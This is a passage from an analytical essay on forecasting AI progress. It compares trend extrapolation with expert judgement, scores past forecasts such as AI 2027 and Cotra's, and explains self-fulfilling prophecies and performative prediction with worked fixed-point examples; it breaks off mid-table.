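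Kurzweil's account of past progress is very close to that of Ge and colleagues, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. For Ge and colleagues, the exponential depends on new breakthroughs, which Kurzweil is confident will keep arriving. Because both sides accept the same shape for the past, fitting the curve more precisely won't resolve their disagreement. It depends on whether they expect successor technologies to keep appearing, as Fisher and Severini would predict.

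However, evidence can bear on a question of that kind. Researchers can count how often a new method has arrived in time to replace a fading one, and they can make forecasts whose outcomes depend on whether the series continues. The critic who admitted being wrong about the trend lines was responding to new results, which suggests that the disagreement is not purely philosophical. Fisher and Severini's argument is most convincing against strong transformationalists, who need all their assumptions to be certain. A weak transformationalist can assign each assumption a probability and lower it when the evidence changes.

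Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, draws the line between the camps differently in his essay for the foundation, *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026). He compares AI to a tsunami that many people are underestimating because of "exponential blindness", a tendency to keep underestimating the pace of progress. His main example is Ge and colleagues' paper, which predicted a plateau on the day OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the exponential trend.

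The example is a fair criticism of the paper's simple S-curve, but it poorly illustrates a contrast between empiricists and extrapolators, because Ge and colleagues were also extrapolating, with a different curve. Anyone who says that progress will slow is also predicting beyond the data.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI is improving but doubt that its effects on society will keep pace. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work, and argue that each stage moves at its own speed. Factories took around 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines around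 it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's economic effects will probably take decades, even if its test scores rise quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor had made part of this case earlier in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* (2022), which listed several "errors of extrapolation" by AI researchers, including ignoring differences between fields, overlooking the gap between laboratory and real-world performance, and assuming that past trends will continue. The post dismissed the idea that existing methods plus more hardware might be enough for AGI as having lost touch with reality, but language models have since advanced much further than its tone suggested. Its example of self-driving cars has held up better as a lesson about timing. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but they arrived years after their developers had promised them.

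Naam found a gap between benchmarks and everyday work at OpenAI and Google. This supports the point about laboratories and the real world, since those companies have strong reasons to use their models well. The gap would presumably be larger in a hospital or a court, where mistakes do more harm and the law restricts who may make decisions.

The argument from slow adoption is weakest for AI research itself. An AI company doesn't have to wait for customers, regulators or a new generation of managers before using its own model to write code and run experiments. Electricity did far less to speed up its own improvement. If AI speeds up its own development inside a few companies, its abilities could advance a long way before most of the economy changes much. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that even very capable AI must pass through the slower stages before it affects most people's lives. That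 is plausible for employment and productivity, but less so for harms such as cyberattacks, which need only a few people to adopt the technology.

Forecasters therefore need separate evidence for each stage. A trend in time horizons can support a prediction about the software tasks that models will complete in 2028. Predicting how many accountants will have jobs that year also requires data on how quickly firms adopt such models and how adoption changes their staffing.

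## Checking how past extrapolations turned out

The National Research Council notes that nobody can know in advance whether a forecast is accurate, so readers have to judge it partly by how similar forecasts turned out. Many forecasts of AI and of older technologies can now be checked against what happened, but a careless check can make almost any forecaster look accurate.

### How to score a forecast fairly

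A forecast needs a date and a rule for settling it. Otherwise, someone who says that AI will soon master difficult mathematics can claim success after any good news. *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026*, a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, had both. The answer was no, but an AI reached that score within the next nine months, so people who answered yes were closer than the result suggests. Also asking them when an AI would reach it would have shown this.

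The rule should also specify which version of a test counts. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. If some of the official answers were wrong, even a perfect model would have lost marks before the update, so earlier and later scores may not be comparable.

A common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International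 Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, for a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts gave 8.6 percent, for a score of 0.84. Events with a 2.3 percent chance do sometimes happen, so one miss is only weak evidence of poor forecasting, and scorers average over many questions.

That average means little unless it is compared with a baseline's average score on the same questions. The baseline can be as simple as "nothing will change" or "the recent trend will continue". The forecaster's skill is then 1 − (forecaster's average score ÷ baseline's average score). If the forecaster averages 0.15 and the baseline 0.20, the skill is 0.25. A negative skill means the baseline predicted better than the forecaster.

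People also remember hits and forget misses, so a scorer should list every forecast before checking any. Even then, some forecasts go unchecked. In 2012 Carie Mullins, an analyst working for the US Department of Defense, led a team that collected 2,279 technology forecasts. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that 2,092 were specific enough to assess, and that the team checked 1,055 of them against later evidence. If 70 percent of the checked forecasts had come true but only 40 percent of the other assessable ones, the success rate for all 2,092 would be about 55 percent, well below the published 70 percent.

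### Extrapolation against expert judgement

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of a forecast, such as its method, its subject and where it appeared. Only two made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts did better than long-term ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The forecasts were as likely to put events too late as too early, which doesn't fit the common belief that technology forecasters are usually overoptimistic.

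Long-range forecasts can still succeed where a trend is steady. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future*, checked the technology forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000*. About 80 percent of those on computing and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to clear trends of rising capability and falling cost in computing and communication, which were already visible in 1967 and then continued. Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) likewise rates the accuracy of 1990s forecasts for 2020 as "respectably high".

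These three studies leave many questions unanswered. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting*, writes that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to judge, rarely include probabilities and usually have no baseline for comparison. Without a baseline, a score of 80 percent could mean that the forecasters were skilled or that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser found that all three studies share many of these limits.

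Two later studies compared extrapolation with another forecasting method. In one of them, *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' predictions of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law. The forecasts from the two laws were more accurate than the experts' predictions, and their ranges included the actual costs more often. But every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policies and markets had changed the energy sector, making progress faster than the old trend.

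The 2022 tournament is the most direct test, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. Individual experts and superforecasters easily beat educated members of the public, but they did not beat the no-change rule or a rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to show that the group beat trend extrapolation. The choice of questions somewhat favored the simple rules, since many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

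The tournament's forecasters gave AI progress too low a probability, but they expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as was actually captured, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Forecasters' short-term accuracy was not associated with any particular view of the long-term risks to humanity, so readers cannot use it to judge whose forecast for 2100 to believe.

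Extrapolation does much worse when the forecaster goes from a trend to detailed claims about how people will live. Luu's *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* puts the accuracy of Ray Kurzweil, who relies heavily on exponential trends, at 7 percent. Computing power kept growing quickly, but knowing that was not enough to predict which products people would want or when they would use them.

### *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth*

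Critics of AI forecasts often cite two books about population and resources. *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) presents them as forerunners of *AI 2027*, with charts and simulations giving "illusory objectivity" to fears about exponential growth.

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, began *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines killed millions in that decade, not hundreds of millions, and food production grew faster than population. Ehrlich's population trend held up fairly well, since the world went from about 3.5 billion people in 1968 to 7 billion by 2011, but he was wrong about food. World food output per person had been rising during the 1960s, so extending both trends would have produced a better forecast than his.

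Ehrlich later replied that the book offered scenarios, not predictions, which is hard to reconcile with its flat statement about the 1970s. He also said that hunger had still killed enormous numbers of people. Defenders argue that such warnings encouraged governments to act. That may be true of family planning, but the new wheat and rice varieties that did most to raise harvests were already spreading when the book came out.

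*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues, is harder to score. Critics say it predicted that the world would run out of oil and several metals before 2000. One of its tables showed that known oil reserves would last 20 years if consumption kept growing exponentially. If that was a forecast, it was wrong, because oil companies kept finding more oil. Defenders answer that the table was an illustration, and that it also gave 50 years if reserves turned out to be five times as large.

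In the book's main scenario, which came from a computer model called World3, industrial output and population fall during the twenty-first century. Defenders point out that this decline is not yet due. In 2008 the Australian researcher Graham Turner found that 30 years of data matched the main scenario well. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found a closer match with two other scenarios, one that assumed twice the resources and one that assumed rapid technological progress. The scenarios stay close together for decades before they separate, as an exponential and an S-curve do, so a good match so far is weak evidence that the decline will follow.

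### Would a simple rule have beaten the AI forecasters?

Several groups have recorded dated forecasts of AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, most of whom were early in AI careers and expected very capable AI soon. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports LEAP's results from April and May 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews forecasts by LEAP, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025.

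The table compares some of these forecasts, plus one of Cotra's and one from *AI 2027*, with what a simple rule would have predicted.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (survey) | $30.4 billion | $19.2 billion, if revenue triples in a year |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | 2% (survey) | 0.625% | 0.45%, if nothing changes |
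| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, mid-2025 | 85% (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% | 72%, if nothing changes |
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September | 60%, if the odds of success rise as in 2025 |
| 50 percent time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours (Cotra) | About 40 hours in November | 18 hours on the trend since 2019, 51 on the trend since 2024 |
| 80 percent time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May | 3.7 hours on the trend since 2019, 5.8 on the trend since 2023 |

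In every row, at least one simple rule comes closer than the forecasters or, in the last row, seems likely to. But the closest rule is sometimes "nothing will change" and sometimes the steepest trend available, and it is much easier to pick the right one afterwards. The FrontierMath rule falls far short even though it uses a score from the end of 2025, after Todd had made the forecast. Some of that shortfall may come from the June corrections to the test.

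Simple rules don't always predict better than people, either. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. The survey did worse on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where the median forecast was 62 percent and the result was 82. Epoch AI suggests that many of the respondents who explained their answers had argued that the tasks were hard instead of extending earlier scores.

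### Choosing between the slow trend and the fast one

Cotra's forecast shows how much a prediction depends on which trend is extended. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, then raised the estimate to 24 because progress might have sped up. Within weeks, one model's horizon was measured at about 12 hours, and in March Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

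The best models had reached about 40 hours by November. The January forecast was therefore too low and the March one looks too high, although METR's change of tasks makes both comparisons rough. With METR's original tasks, the trend since 2023 would have given about 23 hours for the end of the year, almost the same as Cotra's January forecast. The trend since 2024 would have been closer than either forecast. Cotra did not take the 12-hour measurement literally, and based the March guess on other evidence too. The model measured at 12 hours had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 software tasks thought to take people more than eight hours. Agents had also written a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, and ten more months of fast progress seemed likely.

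The LEAP experts seem to have forecast growth close to the slow trend. When their survey opened on 20 April, the best 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. If it doubled every 196 days, it would reach 3.7 hours by the end of the year, close to the experts' forecast of 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes. Todd had forecast about 6 hours, close to what the trend since 2023 implies.

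Todd's other forecasts were often halfway between the long-run trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and Todd now thinks this is a main reason they were too low. That seems harsh, since nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. A forecast between two trends will be less accurate than the trend that turns out to be right, but it avoids the very large error that could come from choosing the wrong one. Todd also admits underrating early gains on benchmarks, where a rise from 2 to 4 percent can be as big a step as one from 10 to 20 percent.

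Most other forecasters underestimated progress even more. Todd expected the best AI to score 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. His forecast was well above the average for experts and superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only about a quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 percent by 2030. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

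These misses are weaker evidence against the forecasters than the same number of independent misses would be. If AI progress speeds up, forecasts of coding scores, mathematics scores and revenue will all be too low, so a year and a half of such misses is closer to one large surprise than to a dozen separate ones. The same people's forecasts could all be too high if progress slows.

For some important events there was no trend to extend. In December 2024 more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent, partly because solving a problem with a known answer seemed very different from having a new idea. FrontierMath scores were rising quickly, but forecasters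 would have had to judge what score corresponded to an original proof. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who foresaw how fast AI would solve open problems. But when enough people make bold forecasts, some will be right by luck, so a single success is weak evidence that Schmidt's method was good.

Todd thinks company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Readers who took "in six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on national output or employment, where it was hard to be more accurate than the no-change rule.

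Cotra also made ten forecasts about particular tasks, giving five an 80 percent chance of happening by the end of 2026 and five harder ones 20 percent. If those probabilities were right, about four of the first group and one of the second should happen. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, scores them as of mid-August. AI had played a Pokémon game well enough and solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and it could probably make a simple visual novel. A short film looked close, and it was unclear whether AI could organise a children's party. Among the harder tasks, AI had arguably produced the mathematics for a publishable paper but was far from being able to organise a wedding.

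The totals were already close to what the probabilities implied for December. Cotra estimates that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than expected, with mathematics furthest ahead. Cotra did the scoring with help from AI models. Cotra also notes that AI finds easily specified tasks easier, so the list may overstate progress in ordinary work.

### How fast events have followed *AI 2027*

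Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, score it by pace. If the scenario has something happening after 12 months and it takes 16, the pace is 75 percent. They grouped their 15 quantitative predictions for 2025 by subject and averaged the groups, which gave 58 to 66 percent. A plain average of the predictions gave 75 percent, which is higher because seven of the 15 concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule.

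One prediction can be scored in two ways because the graph they had shared contained an error. The 80 percent time horizon grew at only 66 percent of the pace in that graph, but at 104 percent of the pace in a typical run of their model. The 66 percent figure is a fairer score for the published forecast, since readers saw that graph, while the 104 percent figure is more useful for judging the model behind it.

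By August 2026 the group's estimate was 70 to 90 percent, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Some of the rise may come from the group's removal of old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. One of these, SWE-bench Verified, had been among its clearest misses. An overall score should still include such misses, even when there are good reasons to stop tracking an old benchmark.

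Revenue has exceeded the scenario's forecast. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate, because China did not merge its AI projects as the scenario described. The authors say their biggest error was in forecasting public concern about AI, although they suspect that they chose a poor survey to measure it.

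### Technical forecasts and political ones

Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that this pattern is general. Nardo says that people who took straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously have a good record on AI capabilities but a much worse one on politics, geopolitics and culture. Extending a graph can't show, for instance, whether the United States and China will negotiate. As governments and the public start to react to AI, these subjects will matter more, and a good record on benchmarks will become a poorer guide.

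Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scores 35 of its predictions for the first three years.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

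In total, 19 of the 35 predictions were right, and accuracy fell from year to year, as one would expect. The evaluator spent about an hour on the scoring, relied mostly on intuition, and had the impression that specific technical claims did better than claims about society. The only comparison was with Isaac Asimov, which was not a proper one because his predictions were made an average of 36 years ahead.

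A second look at the essay only partly supports Nardo. In an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo accepts that his predictions about AI propaganda and about the internet splitting into separate ideological worlds were largely wrong. But he also got physical and technical matters wrong. He expected new chip factories to ease the chip shortage by 2024 and developers to train AI agents on games. One of his political predictions, American restrictions on chip exports to China, came true, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022.

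The scorers disagree even on some technical claims. Kokotajlo wrote that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024. The evaluation lists this among his most impressive predictions, while Collier says it did not come true, because developers did train some bigger models. Defining "substantially bigger" in 2021 would have settled the disagreement.

Kokotajlo's account of his methods also complicates Nardo's explanation. He extended a trend to predict the size of models, but he reached his best-known prediction, that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, by asking what the obvious next step would be. Part of his worst failure, however, came from extending a trend. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be using moderation to favour the left, and he assumed that they would go on to do the same with AI. Instead the practice became unfashionable, and some companies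 switched sides. A few executives can reverse a moderation policy in a week, but they can't do that to a trend in computing costs, because it reflects the work of many thousands of people.

Other records mostly show the same pattern. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who extended trends in compute and algorithms to predict AGI by 2027. Three major predictions were on track, four were undecided or too early to grade, and one was clearly wrong. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fade, matters for the essay's argument about rivalry between countries. In the survey for 2025, respondents overestimated public concern about AI threefold. But they underestimated revenue by almost half, though it too depends on customers as well as technology.

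Social forecasts may also look worse than technical ones because their outcomes are harder to measure. Kokotajlo says he still doesn't know how much AI propaganda there is, since the people running it don't publish their results. Nardo is probably right that capabilities have been easier to forecast than politics, but the evidence so far is a small sample of forecasts, largely from one forecaster.

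In August 2026, the AI Futures Project decided that its forecast dates would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. This is more honest than guessing at politics, but it makes the forecasts harder to score. If a law delays AI by three years, no one will be able to tell from the missed date whether the forecast was right.

### What accuracy leaves open

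Recht, who teaches a course on the history of forecasting, isn't impressed by how much of *AI 2027* has come true. He calls such works "design documents, not forecasts" and argues that the scenario drew on conversations with engineers and speeches by executives and investors, so it describes what AI companies already intended to build.

Recht's explanation fits much of the same record as Nardo's. AI companies decide how much compute to buy and which skills to train, but they don't control the Chinese government or American public opinion. Forecasts about compute and AI skills would therefore do better than forecasts about governments and public opinion whether capabilities are easier to predict or companies were carrying out a plan. Company leaders' fairly good record also fits both explanations, because a chief executive who predicts a product can order staff to build it.

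Carrying out a plan is also different from acting on a published forecast. AI companies might have spent the same money if nobody had written *AI 2027*, or some investors might have put in more because they had read it. A scorer would count the forecast as correct in both cases.

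## Working out whether a forecast will change its own outcome

A forecast's accuracy can't show whether it influenced its own outcome, so the forecaster has to work out what would have happened if the forecast had been different or unpublished. Sociologists and philosophers first described this problem, and economists and computer scientists later put it into equations.

### Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy and Popper's Oedipus effect

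The American sociologist Robert Merton named the effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He used the term for a belief that is false at first but changes people's behaviour in a way that makes it true. His best-known example is a run on a sound bank in 1932. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, doesn't alter its orbit. Merton warned that people who make self-fulfilling prophecies rarely learn from them, because they can cite the outcome as proof that they were right from the start. A footnote uses the term "suicidal prophecy" for one that defeats itself.

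Merton also showed how to test for the effect. Many white trade unionists in the United States said they excluded Black workers because those workers broke strikes. Merton argued that the exclusion led to the strikebreaking, because workers shut out of ordinary jobs by the unions had little choice but to take strikebreaking ones. Strikebreaking by Black workers almost disappeared in industries where unions began to admit them.

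Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek myth, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father and marry his mother. His parents abandon him to prevent it, so he grows up without knowing who they are and does both. Popper used the term whether the prediction helps to cause the event or to prevent it. His example in *The Poverty of Historicism* is a forecast that share prices will rise for three days and then fall. Traders who believe the forecast sell on the third day, so prices fall a day early and the forecast is wrong.

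This makes social theories hard to test, because people's reactions to a forecast may make it succeed or fail, whether or not the theory behind it is true. Popper thought that natural and social scientists should test theories in the same way, by checking their predictions. *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that he never managed to reconcile this view with the effect he had named.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, defines Merton's idea more strictly, with two requirements. The first is that the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else. The second is that some of the people involved don't see that their belief caused the outcome. The second requirement excludes conventions such as driving on the left, since British drivers know they do it because everyone else does. Only the first requirement matters for judging a forecast's influence, because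 a forecast can change events even if everyone understands how.

That requirement is hard to meet, and even bank runs, a plausible and famous example, often don't meet it. Runs did force some sound American banks to suspend withdrawals in 1893. But economic historians who compared the banks that failed in the 1930s with those that survived found that the two groups already differed in important ways before the panics. This was true even in Chicago in 1932, the setting of Merton's story. Biggs concludes that there is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks.

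### Six routes from a forecast to its outcome

The table takes a forecast that a new technology is five years away and shows how people might react to it.

| Route | What people do | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Investors fund companies that are developing the technology | Brings it closer |
| Imitation | Firms copy others that took the forecast seriously | Strengthens whatever the first firms did |
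| Coordination on a shared date | Suppliers and customers all plan to be ready in five years | Pulls arrival towards the date, from either side |
| Fear of rivals | Companies or governments hurry to avoid coming second | Brings it closer, perhaps sooner than forecast |
| Policy | Governments subsidise the technology or restrict it | Either way |
| Precaution | People guard against the harm they expect from it | Makes a forecast of harm less likely to come true |

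Investment can make a forecast come true for a while even if nothing else supports it. In 1920 Charles Ponzi, a swindler in Boston, promised investors a 50 percent return in 45 days. According to Biggs, a grocer recruited seventeen investors in January, who put in about $100 each, and the scheme had about 20,000 investors in July. Ponzi paid the early investors with the later ones' money, so they got the promised return, and the amount invested each month quadrupled. The scheme eventually collapsed because it had no real business to produce the returns. Similarly, a forecast that investment in a technology will surge can quite easily bring about that investment, but a forecast that the technology will work comes true only if the research also succeeds.

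Biggs describes an online experiment that shows the strength and limits of imitation. Researchers let people download songs and see how often others had downloaded each one. Partway through, they reversed the popularity figures for some users. Unpopular songs then gained downloads and popular ones lost them, but over time the very best songs climbed back up the ranking.

Fear of rivals can lead people to act on a forecast they don't quite believe. Suppose missing a real race would cost a company $10 billion, while preparing for one costs $1 billion. Preparing is worthwhile if the company thinks the race has more than a 10 percent chance of being real. When its rivals see it preparing, they think the race is more likely. Merton describes the same spiral between two countries that think war is inevitable, where each treats the other's defensive measures as a threat.

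The same arithmetic can also justify precautions, which have the opposite effect. A forecast that a technology will be powerful and dangerous may both attract investors and alarm regulators. Finding one way a forecast influenced events therefore doesn't establish the size, or even the direction, of its overall effect.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

The simplest way to combine the routes is a straight-line formula:

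y = a + b × f

Here f is the published forecast and y is the outcome. Suppose y is what companies will spend on a new technology next year, in billions of dollars. Then a is what they would spend if the forecast had no influence, and b is how much each extra billion in the forecast adds to their spending.

If a = 20 and b = 0.5, a forecaster who ignores the effect publishes 20, and companies spend 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 30. If the forecaster publishes 30 next, companies spend 35, and if the forecaster then publishes 35, they spend 37.5. If the forecaster keeps publishing the latest spending figure, the forecasts approach 40, which is correct because 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40. A forecast that is correct after people have reacted to it is called a fixed point. Setting y equal to f and solving gives f = a ÷ (1 − b).

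At this fixed point, half of the $40 billion comes from the forecast. For any b between 0 and 1, the forecast's share of the outcome at the fixed point is b.

If companies hold back because they expect a crowded market, b is negative. With b = −0.5, publishing a forecast of 20 yields an outcome of 10, publishing 10 yields 15, and publishing 15 yields 12.5. The forecasts are alternately too high and too low, and they settle at about 13.3 (20 ÷ 1.5).

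| b | Correct forecast if a = 20 |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 13.3 |
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 200 |

When people respond strongly to a forecast, a small error in b causes a large error in the forecast. If b is 0.8 and the correct forecast is 100, a forecaster who thinks b is 0.9 will calculate 200.

Repeatedly revising a forecast may also never reach the correct one, even when it exists. With b = −1, the correct forecast is 10, but a forecaster who starts at 20 gets an outcome of 0, then publishes 0 and gets 20, and alternates between the two forever. With b = 2, spending exceeds each forecast and keeps rising, from 20 to 60 to 140 and beyond.

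To estimate b, a forecaster could compare two forecasts. In the first example, raising the forecast from 20 to 30 raised the outcome from 30 to 35, so b appears to be 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5. But this assumes that a stayed the same. The numbers would be identical if nobody had read the forecasts and spending had grown from 30 one year to 35 the next anyway. So the forecaster may be unable to tell from the record alone whether the forecasts raised spending or just kept underestimating a growing market. Telling the two apart requires something like the song experiment, in which researchers change what people believe and hold everything else constant.

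### More than one correct forecast

A straight line has at most one fixed point unless every forecast is correct, but real responses needn't be straight. Suppose chip companies are deciding whether to switch to a new size of silicon wafer. Ten percent will switch whatever happens and 10 percent never will. The other 80 percent will switch only if they expect enough of the industry to do so, since suppliers won't make machines for a size that few companies use. If they differ in how many others they need, the response to a forecast is S-shaped. One such curve gives the percentage that switches as:

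y = 10 + 80 ÷ (1 + e^(−(f − 50) ÷ 10))

This curve has three fixed points, at about 12, 50 and 88 percent. If everyone believes the forecaster, any of the three would come true once published. The forecaster therefore can't use accuracy to choose among them, and the choice determines which outcome occurs.

The middle one is unstable. Starting from 45, repeated revision gives 40, 32, 21, 14 and 12. Starting from 55, it gives 60, 68, 79, 86 and 88. Two first forecasts that differ by 10 points end up 76 points apart.

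Forecasters rarely have that much power, because companies read several forecasts, may doubt all of them, and know some things that forecasters don't. Several fixed points are also possible only if, somewhere in the range of forecasts, raising the forecast by one point raises the outcome by more than one. That is plausible for a product that is useful only if others adopt it too, but much less plausible for, say, next year's rainfall insurance claims.

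### When does a correct public forecast exist?

After Merton's essay, some worried that people's reactions to a social forecast might make it impossible to publish a correct one. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, addressed this worry by considering the price of a commodity whose suppliers read price forecasts. In a separate paper that year, Herbert Simon considered an election in which voters read the polls. In both papers, they proved that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome is bounded and responds continuously to the forecast.

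The proof is short for a single quantity. Let f be the forecast of a candidate's vote share, from 0 to 100 percent, and let R(f) be the share the candidate gets after voters see the forecast.

1. If the forecast is 0, the result can't be lower than the forecast, so R(f) − f is zero or more.
2. If the forecast is 100, the result can't be higher, so R(f) − f is zero or less.
3. If R is continuous, R(f) − f can't jump over zero as the forecast rises from 0 to 100. It must equal zero somewhere, and the forecast there is correct.

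Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, from topology, extends this to many quantities at once. For an example with one quantity, suppose a pollster privately expects a candidate to get 48 percent, and knows that each point by which a published poll falls short of 50 lowers the candidate's share by a fifth of a point. The pollster should publish 47.5, because that is 2.5 points short of 50 and so lowers the result by half a point, from 48 to 47.5.

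The proof fails without continuity. Suppose a bank is certain to fail unless the government guarantees its deposits, and the government does so only if the published probability of failure is at least 50 percent. The bank survives if the forecast is 50 percent or higher and fails if it is lower, so no forecast is correct. If the guarantee instead grew more generous as the forecast rose, so that the chance of failure fell smoothly from 100 percent to zero, some forecast in between would be correct.

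Votes aren't strictly continuous either, because they come in whole numbers. With millions of voters this hardly matters, since a forecast that is off by one vote is good enough. It matters far more when a single government or a few large companies decide, because then one choice can change the whole outcome.

Publishing a forecast adds more difficulty than Grunberg and Modigliani thought. They concluded that the main difficulty in forecasting society is making a correct private forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know the whole function R, including how much people will believe the forecast. A correct forecast may therefore exist that no forecaster can find. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in economies with uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast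 may not exist at all unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

Palacio-Vera's own model divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. When a large share of people are hermits, behaviour tends to settle down as they learn from their mistakes. In that case, if a correct private forecast is possible, a correct public one is too, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people will believe it. When nearly everyone is a tracker and they all trust the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even if the forecaster couldn't have made a correct private one, because the announcement decides the outcome.

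### Performative prediction

Computer scientists face the same problem when people use a model's predictions to make decisions. A prediction is performative if it changes the distribution of the outcomes it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default and charges the risky ones more interest, which makes them more likely to default. The bank's model has then changed the data later used to judge it.

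Statisticians usually choose the model with the smallest average error on a fixed set of data. Here the data depend on the model. Perdomo and colleagues write θ for the model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it, and ℓ for the error on one case Z. The performative risk is the average error on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z coming from D(θ)

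A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces, so refitting it to that data changes nothing. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which measures how badly a model does on the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that stable and optimal models can differ. In a version with simple numbers, the chance of heads is 70 percent plus a fifth of the amount by which the published forecast of heads exceeds 50 percent.

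| Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (ignores its own effect) | 74% | 0.194 |
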